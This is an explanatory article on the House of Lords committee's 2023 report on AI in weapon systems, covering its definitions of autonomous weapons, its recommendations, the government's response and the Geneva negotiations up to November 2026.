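# Lord Lisvane's committee on the international regulation of autonomous weapons

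## The committee and the UN talks it examined

*Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* is a report on military AI by a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The committee published it on 1 December 2023 as HL Paper 16. Much of it concerns how the Ministry of Defence buys software, trains operators and takes ethical advice. In a smaller part on international policy, the committee asked the government to press for early international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, and to lead an effort to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. By then states had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost ten years and had agreed on very little.

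### The inquiry

The chair, Lord Lisvane, is a crossbench peer, meaning he sits with no party, and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, the lower chamber's most senior official. This description comes from *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that later gave evidence. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member, said that Lisvane had earlier spent a good deal of time with the Commons Defence Committee, according to the official record of debates that Parallel Parliament (2024) reprints.

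Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the inquiry into AI in weapon systems. Lisvane had put his name to a different proposal, on the scrutiny of secondary legislation. The Lords usually sets up four temporary single-subject committees each year, and the permanent Liaison Committee chooses the subjects from members' proposals. It received 20 for 2023. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) lists Clement-Jones's subject among the four chosen, along with primary care, secondary education and horticulture. The Liaison Committee suggested that the inquiry ask whether existing law could govern such weapons, what reform was needed if it could not, and what stood in the way of international agreement. UNA-UK, which coordinates the British arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, noted that no committee of either House had concentrated on military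 AI before.

The House appointed 13 members on 31 January 2023 and gave them until 30 November to report (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Several knew defence well. Lord Houghton of Richmond had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and declared interests in several defence and security companies. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on arms control. Hamilton had once been responsible for some military procurement. The others were Clement-Jones, the Bishop of Coventry, Viscount Camrose, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Grocott, and Baronesses Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, Doocey, Hodgson of Abinger and Symons of Vernham Dean. Lord Sarfraz replaced Camrose in March, and Lords Mitchell and Triesman had joined by September.

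Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that every member of the committee came from Britain's political and military establishment, but conceded that this would make the report hard for the government to dismiss. Hamilton, a member who had signed the report, had little faith in its international part. He told the House in April 2024 that he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen on this front", meaning a tightening of the law of war.

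The committee invited written evidence from experts and non-experts and held its first public hearing on 23 March 2023. At its thirteenth, on 7 September, it questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement. According to Drone Wars UK, the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland. The committee had two specialist advisers, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute. Houghton said afterwards that the technical witnesses had disagreed so widely about risks and timescales that the committee never fully lost the fear that it had missed some decisive fact.

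Ministers must reply to a select committee report, normally within two months, but need not do anything else. The government replied to this report in February 2024, and the Lords debated it that April on a motion to "take note", which commits nobody to anything. In that debate the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said the government did not support the call for a swift international agreement, as Computer Weekly reported.

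### Autonomous weapons and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The usual name in the Geneva talks is lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The definition doesn't require AI. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee at its first hearing that even a landmine would qualify as a very rudimentary example (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The ICRC is a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war.

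The important difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone is how the target is selected. A drone pilot picks out a particular vehicle, while the user of an autonomous weapon gives it a target profile, a pattern of sensor data, and sends it out to strike whatever matches. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen. Hinds traced most of the ICRC's legal and ethical worries to that gap in the user's knowledge.

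After two hearings spent on definitions, Lord Grocott asked for a concrete example. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave several, which appear in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 30 March. A warship's crew can switch its Phalanx gun system to an autonomous mode, in which it detects and fires at incoming missiles or aircraft. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is halfway between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area until a mobile radar switches on, then destroys the radar. Boulanin added that designers first meant such weapons to be "fire and forget" but later gave them remote control, so that an operator could steer or abort. He took this as a sign that armed forces still like to keep some control over their weapons.

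Two of the lawyers at the first hearing, Noam Lubell of the University of Essex and Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, thought the category of autonomous weapons was too narrow. They pointed out that an AI system might pick a target from intelligence data and pass it to an ordinary fighter jet. An error by the system could then kill the wrong people even though no autonomous weapon was involved. This is a good objection, and the international agreement that the committee later requested would not address it, because the agreement would cover only lethal AWS.

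The law that governs all this is international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most when someone plans an attack:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and must spare fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Lubell gave the committee two cases that defeat present systems: a short soldier with a real gun beside a child with a toy one, and a wounded man slumped over his rifle beside a sniper about to shoot.
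- **Proportionality.** The harm that an attacker expects to do to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software already estimates the civilian harm. Lubell could not imagine a machine, for now, weighing it against the advantage.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must take steps to limit civilian harm. With an autonomous weapon, Boulanin suggested, that could mean letting it loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours, fencing off the area, keeping a human supervisor who can intervene, or choosing another weapon.

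These duties fall on people and states, not on weapons, which cannot comply with the law or break it. Hinds stressed that IHL also concerns how a person reaches a decision, so a commander who weighed proportionality in good faith, on the information available, may have acted lawfully even if the attack turned out to do excessive harm. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgement earlier, when activating the weapon, and about a class of possible targets. The scene may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

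Another safeguard applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States need not publish these reviews and mostly do not, so outsiders have little means of checking how well the safeguard works. Boulanin had heard of American reviews of autonomous weapons but could not point to a recent case.

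### The Geneva talks up to 2023

States took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that combines general provisions with separate protocols. Each protocol restricts a particular kind of weapon; one bans blinding lasers. States can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon without reopening the rest of the treaty, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons.

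By custom, the CCW decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. This lets the great military powers take part without fear of being outvoted. The drawback is that any one state can block a text that all the others want.

In 2017 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Eighty-six countries took part in its meeting that November, and Airforce Technology reported that 22 of them, including Brazil, Iraq and Uganda, supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 the talks produced 11 guiding principles, none of them legally binding. The Liaison Committee observed that at the end of 2022 the group had still not agreed on how to define the weapons or legislate for them. Charles Ovink, of the UN office that supports the group, told the Lords inquiry that states disagreed even about whether they needed a definition.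 They tended to agree, however, that any description should avoid naming particular technologies, and there was a growing view that states should prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest.

The main division was over whether to make new law. Some states, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots wanted a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges those who join it. Hinds argued that ten years of debate had exposed real differences over what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, and that states needed to settle them in a shared text.

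Answering a question in the Lords, apparently in late 2021, a minister said that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument", according to Parallel Parliament. The Ministry of Defence held that international humanitarian law already supplied a robust framework of principles and was the most appropriate way to regulate new weapons. Lubell broadly agreed. He warned that calling the present rules insufficient would mean admitting a gap, which others could exploit during the years a new treaty would take. But he thought the rules needed to be spelled out in much more detail before a commander could apply them to, say, a swarm of drones.

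In June 2022 the ministry stated that AI weapons which identify and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", and that Britain neither had fully autonomous weapons nor intended to develop them. That October, Britain and the United States were among 70 states behind a statement to the UN General Assembly that called for internationally agreed rules, including prohibitions. The statement is poor evidence of support for a treaty, since neither country wanted one and both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the word "rules".

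In March 2023 Britain joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in submitting a more definite proposal to the GGE, a set of draft articles on autonomous weapons. The full title, as given by the British campaign group Article 36 (2023), refers to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL, so the six states were proposing to spell out what the law already forbade. In May Britain joined 51 other states in a similar statement.

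The committee judged that the past year's discussion in the GGE had led to "no substantive results", and found it surprising that the government still wanted to confine the subject to that group. In November 2023, with the inquiry almost over, Britain voted for a General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem. Drone Wars UK thought that pressure from the committee may have helped bring about the vote, but offered no evidence for the link. The same month, the CCW's members, including Britain, gave the GGE a stronger mandate to draft the main elements of an instrument by 2025, whatever legal form it might later take.

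"Instrument" here means any agreed international text, from a binding treaty to non-binding guidance, as it did for the committee. *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), the committee's summary of its report, presents both binding and non-binding texts as possible outcomes and gives more weight to getting an effective text soon than to its legal form.

### The international recommendations

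The committee numbered its 36 conclusions and recommendations in one sequence. The UK Government, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), reprinted their wording with its answers. Six of them bear on international regulation:

- **4 and 5** (paragraphs 53 and 54): Britain's lack of an operational definition of AWS weakens its hand in international talks, and the government should adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons.
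- **19** (paragraph 161): the government should lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems by which leaders receive warning of a nuclear attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.
- **25** (paragraph 204): states should swiftly agree an effective international instrument on lethal AWS, with Britain as a leader in the effort.
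- **26** (paragraph 212): the government should explain how it will implement at home the 2023 draft articles and the ministry's own five ethical principles for AI.
- **27** (paragraph 213): the government should set out how it plans to become a leader in setting responsible standards for every stage of an autonomous weapon's life.

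## What the instrument would prohibit

In recommendation 25, which the UK Government reprinted in its reply, the committee wrote, "Non-compliant systems should be prohibited." It recommended that states agree on the criteria a weapon must meet to comply with IHL, then prohibit any lethal AWS that fails to meet them. Under the recommendation, human moral agency must be central to those criteria, meaning roughly that a person makes the moral choice to use force and answers for it.

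The committee's only criterion for prohibiting a weapon was moral agency, and it did not explain how much a person has to decide for moral agency to remain. It did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons as a class or name any weapon that it wanted to outlaw.

The committee also told the government to build "meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled AWS that Britain deploys, but did not make this a term of the international instrument. The phrase means that people understand a weapon well enough, and limit it enough, to judge and answer for its effects. The committee conceded that human control is hard to define, because it depends on how transparent the system is, how well the operator knows it, and when, where and for how long the system operates.

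### Two definitions

In Recommendation 5, the committee set out the definitions it wanted Britain to adopt. A "fully" autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone has activated it, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" while its operator does nothing more. "Partially" autonomous systems have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in tasks such as identifying or engaging a target.

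The wording for "fully" autonomous weapons is almost identical to the working definition in the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) of Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 had pointed out that Britain already endorsed those words. Her only objection, in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, was to "lethal", because any weapon can kill and the word therefore doesn't distinguish a type of weapon.

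The "partially" autonomous category is much looser and would cover a great many modern weapons. The committee attached no legal consequence to it. Recommendation 25 refers only to "lethal AWS", so it is unclear whether the instrument would apply to both categories or only one.

The committee wanted a definition of autonomous weapons because it thought Britain could not otherwise make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on particular technologies. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute had given the committee another reason. She said some states set the threshold for autonomy so high that it was "almost sci-fi", which left them free to develop and test such weapons without calling them autonomous. Christian Enemark, another academic witness, told the committee that the government seemed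 to prefer having a policy on AI-enabled weapons to having one on autonomous weapons.

The Lords had complained about this before. In 2018 an earlier committee on AI asked for a panel of "military and AI experts" to rewrite the definition Britain then used, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

### The proposals put to the committee

Richard Moyes, who coordinates Stop Killer Robots and runs Article 36, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June 2023. He counts as autonomous any weapon whose sensors determine exactly where and when it applies force. That covers a large number of weapons already in service, and he did not want to ban all of them. He wanted two prohibitions:

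- **Uncontrollable systems**, which nobody can use with meaningful human control. A weapon might fall into this group because it goes on learning what to attack after launch, or because its user cannot limit how long and over what area it operates.
- **Anti-personnel systems**, which target people.

Moyes proposed rules on use for everything else. The user would have to understand what will trigger the weapon and be able to limit where and for how long it operates. He avoided naming kinds of AI because he expected rules about technology to become outdated sooner than rules about what people must be able to do.

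Moyes opposed anti-personnel systems even if they could be controlled, because he found it dehumanising for a machine to process people as data and kill them. He also argued that carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because that depends on context. Software meant to sort combatants from civilians could instead sort people by skin colour, age or gender. And if an army leaves such a weapon guarding an area, civilians bear the burden of keeping out. Moyes compared this to the anti-personnel landmine, and recalled that the negotiators of the mine-ban treaty had rejected the idea that extra technology could make mines acceptable. Lord Hamilton asked whether he would still ban a gun that killed invading troops on the Korean border if the North Koreans built an identical one. Moyes thought he would.

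Daragh Murray had taken a different view at the committee's first hearing. He said the legal question is whether an attack on a person complies with IHL, and that a well-designed machine, free of fatigue and the desire for revenge, might sometimes do better than a soldier. Georgia Hinds of the Red Cross answered that nobody had evidence for this, and that people who say it are comparing a bad human decision with an imagined good one by a machine. Murray's examples of where AI might do much better were an enemy tank and an incoming rocket, which a ban on anti-personnel systems would not cover.

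Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which belongs to Stop Killer Robots, asked for the same two bans and a positive duty on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. She wanted the scope to extend beyond war and killing. She said a swarm of drones that only immobilised people could still violate a range of human rights. The committee did not adopt this wider scope. Baroness Hodgson later said it had confined itself to lethal systems because it had limited time.

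The Red Cross proposal is close to the campaign's. Hinds defined an AWS as a weapon system that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". Within that wide category, the Red Cross wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot control and limit, and weapons designed and used to apply force against people. States would regulate the rest by limiting how long and where they operate and what types of target they attack.

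The six states proposed narrower prohibitions. Under Article 1 of their draft, states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop only weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control as far as distinction and proportionality require. The draft does not ban targeting people as such. Under one article, commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution where it could reduce the danger to civilians.

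Of these proposals, the committee's conclusions are closest to the six-state draft. They share its definition and its basic rule that states should prohibit what cannot comply with IHL. They also emphasise human agency, as the campaign and the Red Cross do, but omit the separate ban on anti-personnel systems that Moyes, Coyle and Hinds all asked for. They include the limits on duration and area only as factors in judging human control over British weapons.

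The committee also seems to have accepted that some weapons will go on learning in the field. In recommendation 22 it asked the government to show Parliament how it would conduct legal reviews of these weapons, and to set thresholds for reviewing them again. The thresholds would serve little purpose if the committee wanted to prohibit the weapons outright.

### Four weapons, four tests

The differences matter most for particular weapons. In the table, "stated" means that a witness gave the result for that weapon or its type, and "inferred" means that the result follows from the wording of the proposal.

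| Weapon | Committee | Stop Killer Robots | Red Cross | Six-state draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing automatically at incoming missiles | Allowed if its use is lawful (inferred) | Allowed, with rules (stated) | Allowed, with rules (stated) | Allowed, with rules (inferred) |
| Harop munition circling in search of a target | Depends on the criteria states agree (inferred) | Borderline (stated) | Depends on whether people can predict and limit its effects (inferred) | Depends on whether people can anticipate and control its effects (inferred) |
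| Sentry gun set to fire on people | No specific ban (inferred) | Banned (stated) | Banned (inferred) | No specific ban (inferred) |
| Weapon that keeps learning its targets after deployment | No specific ban (inferred) | Banned (stated) | Probably banned as unpredictable (inferred) | Banned if people cannot anticipate and control its effects (inferred) |

Coyle changed her answer on whether to ban the Phalanx gun. On 27 April 2023, Hamilton asked her whether she would scrap it, and pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a human being in it. Lisvane took her to mean that she would ban it, and she replied, "If it is targeting humans, yes." Later in the session she told the committee that she had misspoken. She would regulate Phalanx rather than ban it, because it operates within a narrow time and space, its crew can switch it off, and it does not learn. Moyes said the same of missile defence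 in general.

The best answer to Hamilton's fair question about the pilot is in the written evidence. Minor wanted to prohibit systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Phalanx reacts to the signature of an aircraft or missile, whoever is on board. Under Minor's wording, the trigger is what matters, so a weapon can kill people without being an anti-personnel system.

The Harop is a later relative of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds and attacks radars. Moyes placed it "on the boundaries" of the acceptable. He worried that users find it harder to predict what such a weapon will do as its flight gets longer, the area wider and the target profile more complex. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence alongside him, added that a radar might be on a hospital roof.

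Moyes said sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously in 2023, though nobody was using them in that mode. A gun that could not recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might well fail the committee's test, but states would have to argue that case by case. The six-state draft is more permissive, because it lets commanders operate an autonomous weapon inside a location that is a military objective in order to keep the enemy out, which is what a sentry gun does.

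For Moyes, weapons that learn were the easiest case. If a weapon revises its target profile after launch, its user no longer knows what will trigger it.

### What a ban on unlawful weapons would add

The UK Government replied to recommendation 25 that IHL already prohibits deploying a system in a way that is inconsistent with its principles. Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States were still arguing in March 2026 that existing law was enough. If they are right, the committee was asking states to adopt a prohibition that already exists.

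The sentence containing the ban is open to this criticism on its own. The better defence of recommendation 25 is that its substance lies in the agreed criteria. Moyes told the committee that separate and often secret national reviews cannot produce a shared standard. Minor identified a gap in IHL, which has no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover. Autonomous weapons can extend both. Moyes accepted that rules on these points could count as an interpretation of existing law. They would still be useful, because a reviewer can apply a limit on hours or area more easily than a general duty to distinguish.

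A ban on systems could also apply at an earlier stage than a ban on unlawful uses. The government's reply was about deployment, but an instrument could stop a state from making or buying the weapon.

The moral agency requirement is harder to interpret. Lord Houghton asked at the first hearing whether a commander could delegate a decision to a machine and remain liable if it went wrong. If switching on a Phalanx counts as exercising moral agency, the requirement rules out very little, since someone switches on every weapon. If a person has to decide on each target, it rules out Phalanx, which the committee had shown no wish to ban. The committee needed a standard between the two. Moyes had offered one in his tests of understanding, duration and area, but the committee did not write them into the recommendation. Until states agree on such a standard, the ban adds little to the law.

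Moyes said that his proposed anti-personnel ban stood on "a slightly different footing" from his other rules, because it was more a precaution against future harm than a reading of existing law. That makes it the part of his proposal least open to the government's objection, but the committee left it out.

### The government's refusal to define

The UK Government rejected both definitions. It feared that people would treat any official definition as the starting point for a new treaty against certain types of weapon, although it did not accuse the committee of intending this. It called the prospect a "threat to UK Defence interests" and said the timing was bad given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected on technical grounds that the committee's wording depends on what a system *can* do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls prevented it from ever acting autonomously.

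The Earl of Minto said in the Lords debate that states that disregard the law could use a definition to constrain states that respect it, according to Parallel Parliament.

The technical complaint has some force, but it applies equally to the draft articles, where Britain had put its name to the same word, "can". The states behind those articles limited the wording to the purposes of their own text, so Britain was not strictly contradicting itself. The fear of a ban is weaker, because Moyes, the Red Cross and the six states all began with a broad definition and proposed to prohibit only part of what it covered. Still, ministers were right that a definition is a step towards an instrument. Noam Lubell, who advised the committee against rushing to define AWS, agreed that anyone drafting a legal instrument on a category of weapons "absolutely" has to define it.

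A definition would also have caused the government some embarrassment. Hamilton reminded the House that most major Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx gun. In its automatic mode, Phalanx looks like a fully autonomous weapon under recommendation 5. Minto said in the same debate that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones observed that the lack of a definition allowed the government to say so.

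Lisvane was unconvinced by the refusal and believed that Britain could write a future-proof definition and would have more influence abroad if it did. Lord Browne said that even a provisional definition would help, since it would at least reveal the government's current thinking. He compared regulating weapons without one to making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour". Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, sided with the ministry because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments.

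Hamilton also complained that he did not understand why the committee had heard from so many people who "called themselves Stop Killer Robots". When members asked them about Phalanx, he said, "they said that this did not apply to that". He warned against wanting to stop all lethal robots, because they could decide wars.

The transcript of 8 June does not support that reading of the campaign. Moyes told the committee that missile-defence systems do fall within his definition, but that he would not prohibit them because their users keep them under effective control. Hamilton's reading was understandable, since Coyle's first answer had been muddled and the name Stop Killer Robots can lead people to think the campaign wants to ban every autonomous weapon.

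### The line in the rolling text

States in Geneva have since had to draw the same line. They worked from a rolling text, a draft of an instrument's elements that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed in 2024 and then revised. An early version required only that the weapon be able to select and engage a target by itself. Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as broadly in line with the positions of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots.

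The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) requires that the system be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target. That seems narrower, because a weapon now has to perform all three tasks. But a weapon is not excluded just because it could be used without killing, which deals with Minor's complaint about the word "lethal".

The prohibitions resemble those in the six-state draft. States may not use a lethal AWS that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that is otherwise incapable of lawful use. Nor may they use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, or direct one at civilians. They also may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. A ban on systems could cover these stages before deployment, but a rule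 about deployment alone would not.

The instrument would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for all other systems. To achieve this, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

Under these terms a navy could keep its Phalanx guns, and an army could use a Harop within such limits. The draft does not prohibit weapons that learn, but states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It does not prohibit sentry guns either, but states should restrict lethal AWS to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes firing on people. The draft thus keeps the campaign's anti-personnel ban as a recommendation, which is more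 than the Lords committee had asked for.

In den Bosch's group finished its work the following September, when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the agreed text was not yet public. That November the same states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

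## Treaty or guidance, Geneva or the General Assembly

The Lords committee left open whether the agreement it wanted should be a treaty or non-binding guidance. In its summary of the report, UK Parliament said only that "each approach has its advocates", and Lord Lisvane repeated this almost word for word when he opened the Lords debate on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024).

The committee asked for an "instrument", which it said could be guidance. Drone Wars UK, a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, misread this when it reported that the committee had taken "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty".

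### What each form would do

A state that joins a treaty, or a new protocol to the CCW, breaks the law if it then makes, buys or uses a weapon the text forbids. But treaties take years, and states can stay out. The Earl of Erroll, who was not on the committee, gave the House the example of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain joined it, but "one or two very serious countries", including an ally, did not.

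Guidance creates no new duties, so a state that ignores it breaks a rule only if IHL already contained one. But no parliament has to ratify such a text, and a government that thinks existing law sufficient can sign it without contradicting itself. The UK Government had itself proposed something of this kind, saying it wanted the GGE to write an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to lethal autonomous weapons, together with agreed best practice.

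A non-binding text does not necessarily attract the states that would refuse a treaty. In the Lords debate, Lord Stevens of Birmingham recommended the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy as an alternative form of regulation. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by then, including the United States, France and Britain, but Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had not.

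Leaving the choice open allowed committee members with very different views of the law to sign the same report. Lord Clement-Jones pressed ministers on whether they would answer the call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross for a legally binding instrument by 2026, while Lord Hamilton expected nothing from the law. Leaving it open also meant that states could begin drafting without first settling the dispute that had divided the GGE for years.

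This left recommendation 25 muddled. The committee wrote that non-compliant weapons should be prohibited, but guidance can only list what the law already forbids. A new prohibition would need a treaty. If the committee only wanted the existing law spelled out, ministers could reply that they were already working on that, and much of their written answer listed such efforts.

### The argument over the forum

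Two witnesses wanted the subject to reach the UN General Assembly. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who researches modern war at the University of Buckingham, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June 2023. He had first gone to the CCW about 11 years earlier. He said that Russia decided how ambitious the CCW's agenda was, what it covered and how fast it moved, and suggested that Britain should "perhaps" try to move the negotiation to the Assembly.

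Richard Moyes of Stop Killer Robots asked only that Britain support a resolution inviting the Secretary-General to consult all states. He described the Geneva talks as "a rather stifled pool" and expected the General Assembly to consider the resolution that autumn. He thought Britain could easily support it because it would not settle what the rules should be. *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, by his organisation Article 36, argues for the Assembly on procedural grounds, because every state belongs to it and it decides by majority vote.

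The committee accepted Walker's complaint but not his remedy. Drone Wars UK quotes it as writing that it is not in Britain's interests "to leave international law and norm setting to others", which is nearly what Walker had said. The committee also objected to confining the discussion to the GGE and wanted the talks to extend beyond Geneva, but it did not ask Britain to abandon Geneva. Its recommendation 25 named no forum in which states should agree the instrument.

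The government called the GGE "the most appropriate international forum", and the Earl of Minto, the defence minister, repeated this in the debate.

Each forum has a serious weakness. In the CCW, a single objector can block an agreement. The Assembly can outvote objectors, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, and a treaty that grew out of one would bind only the states that joined. A large majority therefore has less effect than its size suggests if the countries that build the weapons are in the minority. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, named the United States and Russia among the states that have the technology and are reluctant to accept binding rules.

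The resolution that Moyes had predicted came in November 2023. Clement-Jones told the House that it was the UN's first on autonomous weapons, affirmed that international law applies to them and began consultations among states. The resolution left the GGE's work in place. *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, still gave the CCW "pre-eminence", although new processes were gaining support.

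### The government's case against an instrument

Ministers rejected recommendation 25 because they thought IHL was enough and because they expected adversaries to exploit anything new.

The UK Government described IHL as "effective, proven and technology-agnostic". Its rules concern what an attack does, so in principle they need no rewriting when the means of attack changes. On 7 September 2023, James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, gave the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee the example of an anti-tank mine. Nobody intervenes when a vehicle sets it off, but its designers made it for a specific purpose that satisfies the law. Paul Lincoln, a senior official at the ministry, added that British forces put up signs around minefields and follow rules of engagement on when they may lay them.

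Lord Fairfax then asked whether a lack of human involvement would override a weapon's compliance with IHL. Cartlidge fell back on the assurance that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, and said that human involvement was what kept a weapon within the law.

This creates some difficulty for the government. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist, told the committee that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions does not mention human control, because its drafters took it for granted. An instrument would have something to settle whether or not IHL requires human involvement. If IHL does require it, states would benefit from putting the requirement in writing. If not, human involvement is only British policy, and other states are free to do without it.

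National weapons reviews are also a weak safeguard. Lord Browne said that of about 174 countries bound to carry them out, only eight appeared to do so. Sharkey estimated that about 12 states were capable of them. Moyes thought his view of what a commander needs to know and control was not far from that of British officials, but he disagreed with them over whether to turn this into international rules.

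In its written reply, the government predicted that adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to hold back legitimate research while pursuing irresponsible uses themselves. Minto told the House that a swift agreement "would be a gift to our adversaries". He preferred to develop norms with allies and to expose states that used military AI dangerously.

Several peers also had doubts. Hamilton said the committee had heard clear evidence that states did not agree on tightening IHL. Erroll feared that many countries would pay lip service to the law and use it to constrain those who obey it. But his example gives the government little support, because he also said that he agreed "absolutely" with the cluster munitions convention, which some states have not joined.

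Earl Attlee's doubt is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Each side in Ukraine tries to jam the link between the other side's drones and their operators, but a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself can carry on without the link. Attlee argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use such a drone, "absent any relevant treaty", or lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. He expected a suitable treaty to be hard to negotiate even if states made it a high priority. But he was describing what a state would do without a treaty, which is also a reason to want one that covers both sides.

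Lisvane replied to the government in his opening speech, before Minto spoke. He said that if ministers wanted to promote safe and responsible AI, they had to lead in pressing for early agreement, and that reports of AI in the Gaza war showed how urgent this was. Those reports were about software that identifies targets for people to attack, which an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover. He also did not address the argument about adversaries. After Minto's speech, he said only that he and Minto would have to "agree to disagree", at least for the time being.

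He could have pointed out that every state has a veto in the CCW, the government's preferred forum, so Britain could block any text it considered a gift to its adversaries. Minto's warning applies more strongly to a treaty that other states negotiate elsewhere and Russia declines to join, or to one that Russia joins and then breaks.

### The 2023 mandate and the expert group's report

The GGE's mandate of November 2023 was to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", much the same compromise the committee had made. States that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidance could work on one text and argue about its status later.

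The group adopted its report in September 2026, after the 2025 deadline the UK Government had given. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter on the laws of war, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the two countries for whittling away the text. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but his article is the most detailed account of what happened next.

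### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of the treaty's 128 parties, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. States had to decide what to do with the text produced by three years of drafting. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

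Early in the week, a clear majority supported the main proposal, which was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Over the next few days, the majority gave up the proposal piece by piece. The table is based on Løvold.

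| Time | Text under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | This was the starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets now marked the main terms as disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing IHL | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
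| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | States first presumed that the instrument would be a protocol, then dropped the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The reference to binding parts disappeared |
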